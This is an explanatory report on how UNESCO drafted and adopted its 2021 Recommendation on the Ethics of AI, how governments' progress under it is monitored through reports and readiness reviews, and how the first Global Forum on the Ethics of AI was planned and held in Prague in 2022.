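# Why UNESCO Created the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI

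## How UNESCO came to adopt a Recommendation on AI ethics, 2018 to 2021

The Global Forum on the Ethics of AI is an international meeting where ministers and officials discuss the ethics of artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in Prague in December 2022, then in Kranj in Slovenia (2024), Bangkok (2025) and Riyadh (2026). The Forum grew out of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a set of non-binding standards that 193 governments adopted on 23 November 2021 and UNESCO printed the following year. People often describe the Forum as the place where UNESCO monitors what governments have done about the Recommendation. Whether that is right depends largely on what the governments agreed to in 2021.

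### UNESCO and its powers

UNESCO, founded in November 1945, is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its purpose under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) is to contribute to peace and security by promoting collaboration among nations in those fields. All member states meet every two years in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference sets policy, approves the budget and adopts international standards. It also elects 58 member states to an Executive Board, which prepares the Conference's agenda and oversees the programme between sessions. The Conference appoints a Director-General to lead the permanent staff, or Secretariat, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. Audrey Azoulay held that post throughout the drafting of the Recommendation. A Director-General can propose a new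 standard and organise the work on it, but has no vote on the result.

Under the same Constitution, UNESCO may not intervene in member states' matters that are "essentially within their domestic jurisdiction". It can advise a government on its AI policy and ask what the government has done, but nothing in the Constitution allows it to order a change.

UNESCO's claim to work on AI ethics comes mostly from its work on bioethics. In an article for the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), Azoulay pointed to two earlier UNESCO texts, the 1997 declaration on the human genome and the 2005 declaration on bioethics. She also cited a 2017 report on robots by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a UNESCO advisory body. Another UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), had been running its own AI summits. ITU's *The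 Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence*, the description of a 2019 conference session, describes UNESCO's job as leading "not a technical debate, but an ethical one".

### What a government accepts when it adopts a recommendation

UNESCO's Constitution provides for two kinds of international standard. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation goes to every member state but is not binding. The rules of procedure for both (in an edition with amendments up to 1989) describe a recommendation as a text in which the General Conference "formulates principles and norms" and invites states to take whatever legislative or other steps they need to apply them at home. The Conference can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority, but a convention needs two thirds. If a draft convention wins only a simple majority, the Conference may turn it into a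 draft recommendation.

Member states must still put a new recommendation before their competent national authorities within a year of the end of the General Conference session. They must also report to UNESCO on the action they have taken, at times that the General Conference decides. These duties come from UNESCO's Constitution, so they apply even to a government that does nothing with the recommendation. The General Conference considers the reports and publishes its comments.

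The value of such reports is uncertain. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024) examined them for UNESCO's own oversight service. All member states must report every four years on three recommendations about culture, and reporting on the culture standards as a whole involves an average of 56 people per country. Yet the evaluation found that response rates were too low to show regional or global patterns, that governments supplied data about themselves that outsiders could rarely verify, and that the results were little used inside or outside UNESCO. Much of this evidence concerns conventions, which bind the states that report on them, so there is no obvious reason to expect better reporting on a voluntary text about AI.

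### From Azoulay's proposal to a mandate

In its press release on the adoption, UNESCO traced the Recommendation to 2018, when Azoulay "launched an ambitious project" to give the world an ethical framework for AI. She gave her reasons in a mid-2018 interview in UNESCO's magazine, the *Courier*. She said AI would change teaching, research, heritage work and the media, which are all UNESCO's fields. She also said it could widen the gap between people with and without access to it, and that UNESCO would have to help its member states adapt. The editors introduced the interview by calling an international regulatory tool "indispensable".

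In her December *UN Chronicle* article, Azoulay added an argument about coordination. She wrote that companies, research centres, governments and civil society groups were all calling for an ethical framework, but that their initiatives "need more robust coordination". She argued that the discussion had to be global to avoid a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics, and called UNESCO the "natural home" for it. She was more careful than the *Courier*'s editors about the outcome, which makes sense because only the member states could commission a standard. She wrote that a series of regional debates, which had opened in Morocco that month, "could eventually lead, with the agreement of Member States", to a set of key principles.

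She was blunter in early 2019, when she declared at the opening of a UNESCO conference on AI that the time was "more than ripe" to define ethical principles, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*. By then a COMEST working group had finished a preliminary study that recommended a new international standard. The study was due to go to the Executive Board that April, according to a UNESCO announcement reprinted in UP Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance*. Under UNESCO's rules, a proposal for a new standard cannot reach the General Conference's agenda without a preliminary study and prior examination by the Board.

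The General Conference took up the proposal in November 2019. In 40 C/Resolution 37, it agreed that it was "timely and relevant" for UNESCO to prepare a standard on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation", and asked the Director-General for a draft by its next session, in 2021. The wording comes from UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the fullest account of the drafting. The member states had therefore settled the text's legal force before the drafting group existed.

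### Two years of drafting

Under UNESCO's rules, adopting a Recommendation normally takes at least two years, because the General Conference may not vote on a draft until the ordinary session after the one that requested it. The rules also set deadlines for governments to receive each draft and return their comments. Work on the AI Recommendation kept close to this schedule despite the pandemic.

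In March 2020 Azoulay appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 independent experts, with members from every UNESCO region. The group wrote a first version in six weeks between March and May. Japan helped to pay for it, according to UNESCO's working document *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*. From June to August UNESCO held a public consultation, which drew more than 50,000 comments. *UNESCO takes steps towards ethical development of artificial intelligence*, an announcement reprinted in Russian Mind, describes a consultation with experts from 155 countries, other UN agencies, universities, and companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, along with an online survey open to anyone. The expert group then revised its text.

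Governments were slower to engage. They received the draft in September 2020 and had until the end of December to respond, but only 48 member states, about a quarter of the membership, did so. The Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working their comments into the text.

Formal negotiations began on 26 April 2021, when a committee of technical and legal experts nominated by member states met online for five days. It met again from 21 to 25 June. About 300 participants took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, including the United States, which was not a member at the time. The April session covered only a small part of the draft, so the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, arranged informal consultations before the June session. Over twelve days and more than 40 hours, delegates worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The consultations were not binding,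 and some states reopened points in June, but the committee approved most of the paragraphs as the consultations had left them.

### What the states argued about

Most delegations strongly supported the draft, according to UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia. They thought UNESCO was the right forum because nearly every country belongs to it, it has long experience in the ethics of science, and its approach starts from human rights.

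They also wanted the Recommendation to complement existing instruments rather than duplicate them, which was a reasonable aim. The annex to the rapporteur's report lists the AI recommendation of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, along with the G20 principles derived from it, the European Union's ethics guidelines, the work of a Council of Europe committee, and the ITU's AI for Good summits. Apart from the ITU, these bodies have far fewer members than UNESCO, so near-universal membership was the main thing UNESCO could add. In the final text, UNESCO undertakes to work with other UN bodies while "avoiding duplication of work".

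Delegations also disagreed about how ethics relates to law. Some feared that governments might treat human rights as out of date and replace them with ethical principles. The meeting kept human rights law first, with ethical values giving guidance where the technology moves faster than the law.

The arguments most relevant to the Forum were about how far the text should press governments. Russia asked to add the words "on a voluntary basis" to the clause that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought this unnecessary, since everyone knew the text was non-binding, but they accepted it. They then cited the addition as a reason not to weaken the next clause, on the role of business.

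Russia also objected to the section on monitoring and evaluation. Its delegation argued that the section put too much emphasis on evaluation, "which is not for UNESCO to do", and that so long a section was premature in such a new field. Many states disagreed, and the section stayed. They replied that UNESCO regularly develops methods and helps states build expertise, and that the draft already limited one of the disputed tools, an impact assessment for AI systems, to "interested Member States". Gabriela Ramos, the Assistant Director-General in charge of UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, told the meeting that UNESCO was there to support governments with practical tools and guidance. The section's defenders presented UNESCO's part in it as help for governments that wanted it, and nobody in the rapporteur's account argued that UNESCO should inspect or grade governments.

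### The text and its adoption

The Recommendation sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values more concrete, including proportionality, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. Eleven policy areas then apply the principles in advice to governments on subjects such as data, gender, culture, education, labour and health. The Recommendation does not give a single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would need to change with the technology. One of its objectives is to foster "multi-stakeholder, multidisciplinary and pluralistic dialogue" about the ethics of AI, which is a fair description of what a forum does. UNESCO's press release said that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" AI for social scoring and mass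 surveillance, but the text is voluntary and says only that AI systems "should not be used" for those purposes.

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on Tuesday 23 November 2021, by acclamation, as UNESCO noted in a later brochure. Azoulay presented it to the press two days later, as Saudi Gazette's *UNESCO member states adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) correctly reports. The gap probably explains why some accounts date the adoption to the Thursday. All 193 member states adopted the text, but nearly half had sent nobody to the committee that negotiated it, so many governments could only begin serious work on the Recommendation after adopting it.

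UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes Azoulay's statement that week: "The world needs rules for artificial intelligence to benefit humanity." She called the Recommendation a "major answer" to that need, though "rules" is a strong term for provisions that states apply voluntarily.

She then gave states responsibility for applying the framework "at their level". This matches both the voluntary wording Russia had secured and the constitutional limit on interfering in domestic affairs.

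Finally, Azoulay said UNESCO would support its member states in implementing the Recommendation and "ask them to report regularly on their progress and practices". "Ask" is softer than the wording of the Constitution, which obliges states to report, and she did not explain where the reports would go or who would compare them. Formally, the General Conference already had that job, but it meets only every two years and must cover all of UNESCO's business. UNESCO had now promised 193 governments practical help and regular attention to their progress, and the Forum was later said to meet the need for both.

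## What the Recommendation says about monitoring, and how progress is checked

UNESCO promotes monitoring as one of the Recommendation's strengths. In its brochure, it wrote that the Recommendation, unlike other international instruments, has chapters on monitoring and evaluation and comes with two assessment tools. But the published monitoring chapter is only four paragraphs long and leaves most of the work to governments.

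### The monitoring clauses

Under paragraph 131, member states should "credibly and transparently monitor and evaluate" their own policies on AI ethics, in ways that suit their conditions and constitutions. UNESCO "can contribute", but its listed tasks do not include deciding whether a government has complied. It can develop the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), for judging the effects of AI systems, and the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), for finding out how prepared a country is. It can also develop a way to evaluate AI ethics policies before and after governments introduce them, support research on those policies, and circulate data and good practice.

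Paragraph 49 makes a firmer commitment on the tools. It says UNESCO "will" develop the RAM and support work on the EIA. Both are for "interested Member States", so no government has to use them.

Paragraph 133, the most demanding part of the chapter, calls for indicators, agreed standards and targets, and continuous, systematic assessment in proportion to the risks. But it names nobody to write the indicators or agree the targets, and it sets no deadline. Under paragraph 132, all stakeholders, including vulnerable people, should be able to take part in monitoring.

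Paragraph 134 lists mechanisms that member states "may wish to consider", including an ethics commission, an AI ethics observatory, regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new technology and rules) and an "experience-sharing mechanism". The last is the closest the monitoring chapter comes to describing the Forum.

Other clauses give better support for holding an international meeting. Under paragraph 78, governments and transnational corporations should bring AI ethics into discussions at relevant international forums. Under paragraph 60, governments should help all countries, especially poorer ones, take part in talks on AI governance, for example by providing funds and making travel easier. Paragraph 80 encourages governments to work through international organisations to provide "platforms for international cooperation" on AI for development. Paragraph 137 describes UNESCO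 as the principal UN agency for promoting the Recommendation. These four clauses cover discussion, cooperation and publicity, but not checking what governments have done.

No clause in the Recommendation sets up the Global Forum. The resolution adopting the Recommendation and the Recommendation's aims, policy areas and chapters on monitoring and promotion do not mention it, although they propose other new bodies, such as a network of AI ethics officers.

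The clearest account of the Forum's origin is in UNESCO's guidelines for governments reporting on the Recommendation. According to the guidelines, the Secretariat of the Social and Human Sciences Sector drew up a plan for implementing the Recommendation in the two years after its adoption, and the plan included "a flagship annual Global Forum". The Executive Board or the General Conference may have approved the Forum separately, in a decision or a budget, but the guidelines don't cite any such approval. They call the RAM and the EIA "monitoring tools" and list the Forum separately, alongside expert networks and an online observatory.

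### Four different activities

Much of the confusion about the Forum comes from using "monitoring" for activities that have little in common.

| Activity | Who judges | By what criteria | What follows from a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state evaluates its own policy | The government, or a body it chooses | Its own goals, ideally in line with the Recommendation | Whatever the government decides |
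| A state reports formally to UNESCO | The government describes itself; the General Conference considers the reports | UNESCO's questionnaire, which has no pass mark | Possible comments from the Conference, but no penalty |
| A country undergoes a RAM review | An independent consultant or research organisation, with a national team | Indicators in five areas, with no ranking | A roadmap and offers of help |
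| Countries discuss progress at a meeting | Nobody formally | None in the Recommendation | Nothing automatic |

Estonia, for example, sets its own criteria. Its data and AI strategy for 2024 to 2030 tracks the percentage of people who avoid AI or data-driven services because they do not trust them. This is a sensible measure, but another country could reasonably choose a different one.

### The formal reports

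The duty to report comes from UNESCO's Constitution. The Recommendation's monitoring chapter sets no timetable, but UNESCO said in a statement that reports are due every four years (Robotics & Automation News, 2023). The first round seems to have begun in 2024, when UNESCO asked governments to name a contact person by 30 September. If the interval holds, the next reports will be due in about 2028.

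UNESCO told governments that the exercise was meant to map their policies against the Recommendation, collect and share good practice, and find out where countries need help. The questionnaire has sections on promoting the Recommendation, policy, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Many questions call for a yes or no and a short explanation. A government's answers count as its official national report, and UNESCO publishes them only with the government's permission.

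Estonia's report, for example, is dated 11 March 2025 in the culture ministry's document register (Kultuuriministeerium, *Reports from Member States on the Implementation of the 2021 UNESCO Recommendation*, 2025). The justice and digital affairs ministry collected material from government and academic bodies, then sent the draft to public, private and academic organisations for comment. The same legal adviser at the ministry completed and certified the survey.

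Estonia answered yes when asked whether it had a liability regime for harm caused by AI, explaining that its general liability rules apply and that it had no plans for separate ones. It also answered yes on rules for buying AI systems, again mainly because general procurement law covers them. These are fair answers, but a country with a dedicated AI liability law would also answer yes to the liability question. Estonia added that it would implement the Recommendation largely through the structures that the EU's AI Act requires, which makes it hard to tell what difference the Recommendation itself has made.

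The questionnaire also covers the Forum. Estonia reported that it had attended earlier editions and had used neither the RAM nor the EIA, but was interested in a readiness review. UNESCO treats attendance at the Forum as something a government can report, which is different from using the Forum to examine the reports.

It is unclear how many governments answered this round, or whether UNESCO has compiled their answers into a consolidated report, so this section gives no overall findings. An older exercise suggests the number may be low. UNESCO's consolidated report for 2009 to 2012 on a recommendation about education for international understanding and human rights drew on 55 national reports, from well under a third of its members.

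### How a readiness review works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (RAM, 2023) comes much closer to outside scrutiny. It describes a process that field offices can adapt to each country and to the available budget.

First, UNESCO and the government agree to carry out an assessment, sometimes at the government's request. UNESCO seeks the backing of senior politicians and helps form a national team of officials, academics, civil society groups, companies and its own staff. An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team, and the team agrees a work plan.

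The team then works through a long questionnaire covering five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. Some answers are numbers, such as the share of people who use the internet, the number of AI-related PhDs per head or the distance to the nearest data centre, and the team can take many of these from public databases. Other answers need more judgement. If a country has a national AI strategy, for example, the team checks whether the strategy has a budget, a detailed plan and provisions for monitoring, and whether anyone has assessed how well it works.

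The team can hold a workshop halfway through to deal with missing information. It presents a draft report to a wider group for comment at a final workshop. UNESCO publishes the finished report on its observatory website, along with a roadmap it prepares in consultation with the government. The roadmap identifies institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO uses the findings to decide what training and advice to offer.

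This gives a government a more independent view of its position than a form it fills in alone. But the government takes part voluntarily, has representatives on the team and helps shape the recommendations, which nobody can require it to follow. UNESCO presents the process as a cycle in which countries can return for another review to track their progress, but they do not have to. A country that is reviewed only once has a baseline but no later review to compare it with.

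UNESCO stresses that it does not want to rank countries, though people may still read the results that way. For example, the Dutch research organisation TNO announced the Netherlands' review under the headline *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025).

### Chile, from questions to policy

Chile was the first country to publish its review, according to TNO. In a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNESCO (2025) gave the fullest account of what followed, describing the RAM's results in several countries.

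The legal part of the questionnaire covers access to data, including whether a country has a national framework for sharing it and how well the framework works. In Chile, the review found that ministries struggled to coordinate on data quality and on sharing information quickly and securely. UNESCO linked this to other gaps: Chile had no policies on AI and the environment, officials knew too little about governing technology in the public sector, and there was little information on how technology affected women, children and sexual minorities. From this, UNESCO concluded that countries need data rules that apply across sectors, allow secure sharing, ensure quality and include ethical safeguards.

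After the review, Chile passed a cybersecurity law and created a national agency to oversee public and private institutions. Its digital government office worked on a technical standard for open data and a strategy for managing public data, and relaunched the national open data portal. These steps fit the problems the review identified, but UNESCO reports only that they came afterwards, and Chile might have taken some of them anyway.

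Other countries often had more basic difficulties. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet connections, compared with 44% in urban areas, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development and needed nine million more technology workers by 2030. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computing skills, compared with a global average of about 44%. In Senegal, farming and environmental tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in rural areas and in local languages.

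UNESCO raised these difficulties in answer to a question about using AI in science, not about monitoring. They still affect how to read a RAM report, because many of its indicators depend on a country's wealth, skills and infrastructure. A poor country could do badly on them even if its government took the Recommendation seriously.

### Assessing a particular AI system

The EIA examines a single AI system, such as one a government department wants to use, rather than a country, as the RAM does. In a flyer on the Recommendation, UNESCO said it designed both tools because lawmakers cannot regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation.

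Paragraphs 50 to 53 set out what an impact assessment should involve. The people responsible first identify a system's benefits and risks, including its effects on human rights, work, the environment and marginalised groups. They then plan how to prevent or reduce the harm. If the system could threaten human rights, its developers should test it widely before release, in real conditions if necessary. Governments should provide for audits and outside review, and make assessments public where appropriate. Checks should continue once the system is in use, especially in public services.

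This kind of assessment can lead to a clear decision, unlike a readiness review. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should assess their existing and proposed AI systems and prohibit the use of any that would violate the state's human rights obligations. But each authority assesses its own systems, and UNESCO has no power to prohibit a system if the authority misjudges it.

Countries usually learn about the EIA through the RAM. UNESCO's standard plan includes presenting the EIA at the final workshop of a RAM review, where the national team discusses whether to adopt it. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) describes a network called AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, which helps governments with both tools on request.

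### How many countries have taken part

In May 2025, TNO reported that over 60 countries were preparing a readiness review. In its submission for the UN commission's meeting that November, UNESCO said reviews were under way in more than 70 countries, over a third of its membership. That figure covers reviews at every stage, so the number of finished reports is presumably lower. New reports continue to appear. The UN Development Programme published the *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) on 23 November. UNESCO's only figure for the EIA was for a pilot project testing both tools in 18 countries.

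Outside donors pay for much of this work. The European Commission supports the 18-country pilot, and the Patrick McGovern Foundation has funded reviews in 15 countries and Japan in 24. If none of these overlap, the three donors account for 57 countries. Coverage depends on which countries volunteer and where donors want to spend their money, so the countries reviewed are not a representative sample of UNESCO's members.

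In the same submission, UNESCO wrote that the McGovern-funded projects were accountable partly through "global peer review" at the 2025 Forum. This is the strongest link between the Forum and monitoring in any of UNESCO's accounts of the RAM. But UNESCO named no reviewers, criteria or written findings, and elsewhere in the document it described a Forum session that "showcased countries' experiences" with the RAM. Such a session may be useful, but presenting a completed review to others is not the same as having them examine it.

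### Measuring results

UNESCO's *Strategic Results Report, 2024* covers the whole organisation from 2020 to 2023. In it, UNESCO admitted that its monitoring frameworks had no indicators of outcomes, such as better knowledge, skills or practices. It had measured outputs instead, meaning roughly what its programmes delivered.

Even the output measures were unreliable. UNESCO found that their design was inconsistent in several cases, and that some targets were so cautious that many indicators showed very high performance, so it left scorecards out of the report. It also blamed a 20-year-old monitoring system and a stagnant regular budget amid growing demand for reporting.

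The admission applies to the figure of 70 countries, although it was not specifically about AI. The figure measures how widely UNESCO has spread its method, not how many governments then changed a law, trained officials or stopped using a harmful system. UNESCO committed to correcting the design of its indicators and targets in its 2026–2029 programme and budget.

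## How the Forum was planned and first held, 2022

The Forum began as one item in the Secretariat's plan for putting the Recommendation into practice. UNESCO's staff described it several times in 2022 and early 2023, in slightly different terms each time. They mostly wrote about debate, learning or help for governments, and did not use a phrase close to monitoring until after the first meeting.

### Debate, help and monitoring

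An early mention of the Forum is in Squicciarini (2022), *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a slide presentation dated 25 May. Mariagrazia Squicciarini, who ran the executive office of Ramos's Social and Human Sciences Sector, listed the Forum under the heading "Assisting Member States to implement the Recommendation", along with an observatory, a women's network, a pool of experts and analytical work. She didn't explain in the slides what the Forum would do, so they show only that the sector counted it as a form of help to member states.

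UNESCO was a little more specific in the sector's flyer on the Recommendation, where it called the Forum "a central point to debate the challenges of these technologies". The flyer is undated, but it describes the RAM and the EIA as still "to be developed", so staff probably wrote it before the Prague meeting. Of the other items on the list, an expert group would help develop the tools, and the observatory would publish information about policies and "advances on the ground". Besides AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, two further networks would bring in universities and prominent women. If UNESCO meant any of these to track what countries were doing, it was the observatory.

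UNESCO came closest to describing the Forum as monitoring in its *Contribution to the 2022 report to the Commission of Science and Technology*, a submission to a UN commission. It wrote that the Forum was to advance knowledge of the challenges AI raises and "take stock of the progress in implementing the Recommendation". Taking stock involves looking at what governments have done, but it is much looser than what UNESCO calls monitoring elsewhere in the same submission. There, UNESCO is responsible for a UN indicator on public access to information and surveys governments every year. The number of jurisdictions taking part rose from 69 in 2020 to 123 in 2022. None of UNESCO's descriptions of the Forum includes a survey, an indicator or a list of countries to cover.

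UNESCO was also vague about who wanted the Forum. It wrote that the Recommendation "asks UNESCO" to develop the RAM and the EIA, but for the annual event it wrote only that "a need was identified". It said it had consulted member states on the programme as a whole and had their support, so some governments may have asked for a forum, but UNESCO did not name any.

### Why hold a meeting every year

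Mutual learning is the best-documented reason for creating the Forum. In its brochure, UNESCO (2023) described the Forum as a high-level annual event to advance knowledge and "facilitate peer-to-peer learning among governments and other stakeholders". In June 2023, the European Commission agreed to give UNESCO €4 million to help the least developed countries write their own AI laws. In return, UNESCO promised, among other things, to hold an annual Forum for "structured learning" and sharing good practice, according to an announcement on GCED Clearinghouse (2023), a website about global citizenship education.

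UNESCO also recognised that many governments were not ready to regulate AI. In her foreword to the RAM, which UNESCO published in 2023, Ramos wrote that the institutions and capacities of governments "diverge significantly". The Forum was part of an implementation programme whose core aim was to build national capacities, so it is reasonable to count this need among the reasons for the Forum, although UNESCO did not make the connection directly. Although a one-day meeting is too short to train a ministry's staff, it can put officials who are starting to write an AI policy in touch with others who have already written one.

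These two reasons don't quite explain why UNESCO needed a large international event, because officials could already learn from one another in the Group of Friends. More than 70 member states launched this informal network on 3 February 2022, and it meets regularly to share experiences of applying the Recommendation. The Forum added ministers and people from outside government.

Keeping ministers interested after the adoption was probably an important aim, though this is inferred mostly from the format. UNESCO wanted a "high-level flagship event" with a different host country each year, and said several countries had already expressed interest. It runs other annual events in much the same way. In 2022 Uruguay hosted its press freedom conference, Uzbekistan its event on access to information, and Nigeria its media literacy week. UNESCO described its annual days on press freedom and on crimes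 against journalists as "flagship UN events providing high levels of participation and international visibility", which suggests what it expects from a flagship event.

Ramos had already launched a Global Forum against Racism at UNESCO. Its purpose was "to catalyse the political support" that governments had shown for the cause, according to her biography in ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2022), a listing for a UNESCO session on AI. She may well have wanted to do the same for AI ethics.

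UNESCO's reasons for including companies and civil society are only partly documented. Ramos wrote in the 2023 brochure that the private sector was "the major contributor" to developments in AI, and that UNESCO had therefore started working with leading firms. She also mentioned contacts with civil society. Neither group has a vote in UNESCO, although both could comment on the draft Recommendation in 2020. Giving them a regular place in the discussion is a plausible reason for inviting them to a recurring forum, but UNESCO never cited their lack of a vote as a reason for creating it.

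### What Ramos did

Ramos came to UNESCO from the OECD, where she was chief of staff and "sherpa", the official who prepares an organisation's part in summits such as those of the G7 and G20. According to her biography for the 2022 session, she contributed to the G20's adoption of its AI principles. In 2019 she also launched Business for Inclusive Growth, a group of 40 multinational companies that promised to reduce inequality, according to ITU's *High-Level Dialogue* (2021), a listing for an earlier UNESCO event. Much of her work had therefore involved summits, voluntary principles and coalitions of companies, which made the Forum a natural next step for her.

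She oversaw the drafting of the Recommendation, though Azoulay's project was already under way when she arrived. In the 2023 brochure she wrote that it had been an honour to "spearhead this effort", but also that UNESCO had acted under Azoulay's leadership and with a mandate from its member states.

After the adoption, her sector moved quickly to develop the tools. The expert group on implementation already had members by December 2021, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Bucharest Conference on “Building a Global Ethical Framework for AI”* (2022). The Secretariat did the initial research for the RAM and wrote a first draft. The group's more than 20 members split into five teams, one for each area the RAM covers, and the Secretariat revised the draft in response to their comments.

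Some later accounts give Ramos more personal credit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos*, a profile published after she left UNESCO, says she "spearheaded the adoption" of the Recommendation by 194 nations, established UNESCO as a global platform for governing AI, and led readiness assessments in more than 80 countries. But the states decided to adopt the text (193 of them in 2021), and the assessments also depended on willing governments and donors. Project Syndicate's *Gabriela Ramos*, a short author page, more accurately credits her with overseeing the Recommendation's development.

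Her sector planned the Forum, and she promoted it and spoke at the first edition, but it is unclear whether the idea was hers.

### Her argument for public governance

Ramos made her fullest case for government control of AI two weeks after Prague, in an article written with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. *AI in the Common Interest*, which Project Syndicate published on 26 December 2022, argued that the "era of light-touch self-regulation must end".

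Ramos and Mazzucato began with the concentration of power. A few companies in a few places dominate the development of AI and control the data behind it, and the United States and China accounted for 80% of private investment in AI between 2013 and 2021. The public also pays for much of AI's development, so Ramos and Mazzucato thought it should share in the rewards. They added that when governments leave a market to itself, taxpayers usually pay for the damage afterwards, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis, and that with AI, intervening afterwards might not even work.

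Ramos and Mazzucato proposed regulation and more capable governments. They argued that outsourcing had made it harder for the public sector to build its own skills, and that governments should not have to rely on companies for sensitive AI systems. They wanted governments to attach conditions to public funding and to make large technology companies more open. They still thought cooperation with business was inevitable and desirable, because so much of the expertise is in the private sector.

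This is a good argument against leaving AI to companies, but it depends heavily on how governments behave. Ramos and Mazzucato acknowledged that some public authorities already used facial recognition to monitor dissent, and that welfare algorithms could discriminate against families in need. A more capable government could do these things more effectively. They answered that the public sector's use of AI needed a sound ethical basis too, which is right, but they did not explain who would enforce it.

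At a conference in Bucharest that October, Dietmar Harhoff, a member of UNESCO's expert group, pointed to the difficult trade-off between regulation and incentives to innovate. Ramos and Mazzucato expected companies to join in once governments had set sound rules, and did not discuss cases where rules might hold back useful work.

The article does not mention the Forum. Most of what it calls for, such as laws, public investment and skilled officials, must come from national governments, and a meeting can only encourage them to act. Ramos and Mazzucato also warned that companies "can easily capture the agenda" of partnerships with government unless the terms are robust. A forum that invites companies to discuss how governments should regulate them faces a similar risk.

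### The Prague meeting

The Prague Forum followed a series of smaller meetings. In June 2022, UNESCO held a session on the design of the RAM and the EIA. In September, it showed prototypes of both at a regional forum in Namibia. The Bucharest conference on 4 October, which Romania's research ministry organised with UNESCO and two universities, covered inclusiveness and how to turn principles into practice. The Prague Forum covered the same subjects, with more governments present.

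The Czech Republic hosted the first Forum on 13 December 2022, while it held the six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. UNESCO formally backed the event as its patron. Inria Chile, the Chilean centre of a French computing research institute, named the Czech presidency as the organiser. The Forum took place at the Czernin Palace, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Czernin Palace hosted the Global Forum*.

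UNESCO counted over 500 participants, including those online. Inria Chile listed 13 governments, seven of them EU members (Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia and Spain). The others were Argentina, Chile, Ecuador, Indonesia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Not all sent ministers. Chile, for example, sent an undersecretary.

Before the Forum, ActuIA (2022), a French news site about AI, reported that the programme would also include digital ministers from Africa and the Caribbean. GoodAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an account by a company that took part, mentions speakers from both regions. But Inria Chile's list, which may be incomplete, includes no government from either region and none from the least developed countries. Even so, 13 governments is about 7% of UNESCO's membership, and the countries with the least capacity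 to regulate AI seem to have had little part in the ministerial discussion. UNESCO could draw far more ministers when it wanted to, as it did that September, when 135 countries sent their culture ministers to its conference in Mexico.

### A European agenda

The timing gave the meeting a strong European slant. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, and one of the three parts of the programme covered how the Recommendation could complement the Act. Jan Lipavský, the Czech foreign minister, opened the Forum with Azoulay and Mario Nava, a senior European Commission official. They spoke about the leading roles of the EU and UNESCO in setting rules for AI. Ramos called the meeting "a real convergence of the efforts of UNESCO and the European Union". Digitalna koalicija, a Croatian digital skills site, described the discussion as "bringing the European perspective to a global level".

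EU money was also at stake. According to ActuIA, the session on global cooperation would build on talks between the European Commission and Ramos's sector about EU support for applying the Recommendation, particularly in Africa. They signed their €4 million agreement about six months later. They might have done so without the Forum, but it let them show publicly that they were working together.

### Inclusion and the new tools

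The theme was "Ensuring inclusion in the AI world". UNESCO had already used that title for a one-hour dialogue on 20 May 2021, six months before member states adopted the Recommendation, so the theme predated any evidence of how governments were applying it. The dialogue was about preventing AI from creating new kinds of exclusion, including for women, and distributing its benefits fairly. Ramos was on the panel with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and both later gave keynote speeches in Prague. The other panellists were Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission and the heads of a Mexican and a Russian telecoms company.

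The main practical business in Prague was to launch the RAM and the EIA. Each had its own expert roundtable. The RAM roundtable dealt with inclusion, transparency and discrimination, and most of its planned speakers were academics and lawyers. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, joined the Forum to discuss its research on bias in algorithms.

The other roundtable was about involving different groups in ethical impact assessments. Nayat Sánchez-Pi, the director of Inria Chile, argued that developers should assess the ethics of a system throughout its development rather than in a separate check at the end. She wanted the checks built into popular open-source software such as scikit-learn, a machine learning library, so that people without much technical knowledge would benefit automatically. She also called for wider use of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show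 that software behaves as intended.

Marek Rosa, GoodAI's chief executive, spoke about impact assessment from a company's point of view. GoodAI was the only AI company on the roundtable panels that ActuIA listed. The absence of large AI developers from those panels was a serious gap, given how worried Ramos was about the power of a few firms.

### Taking stock after one year

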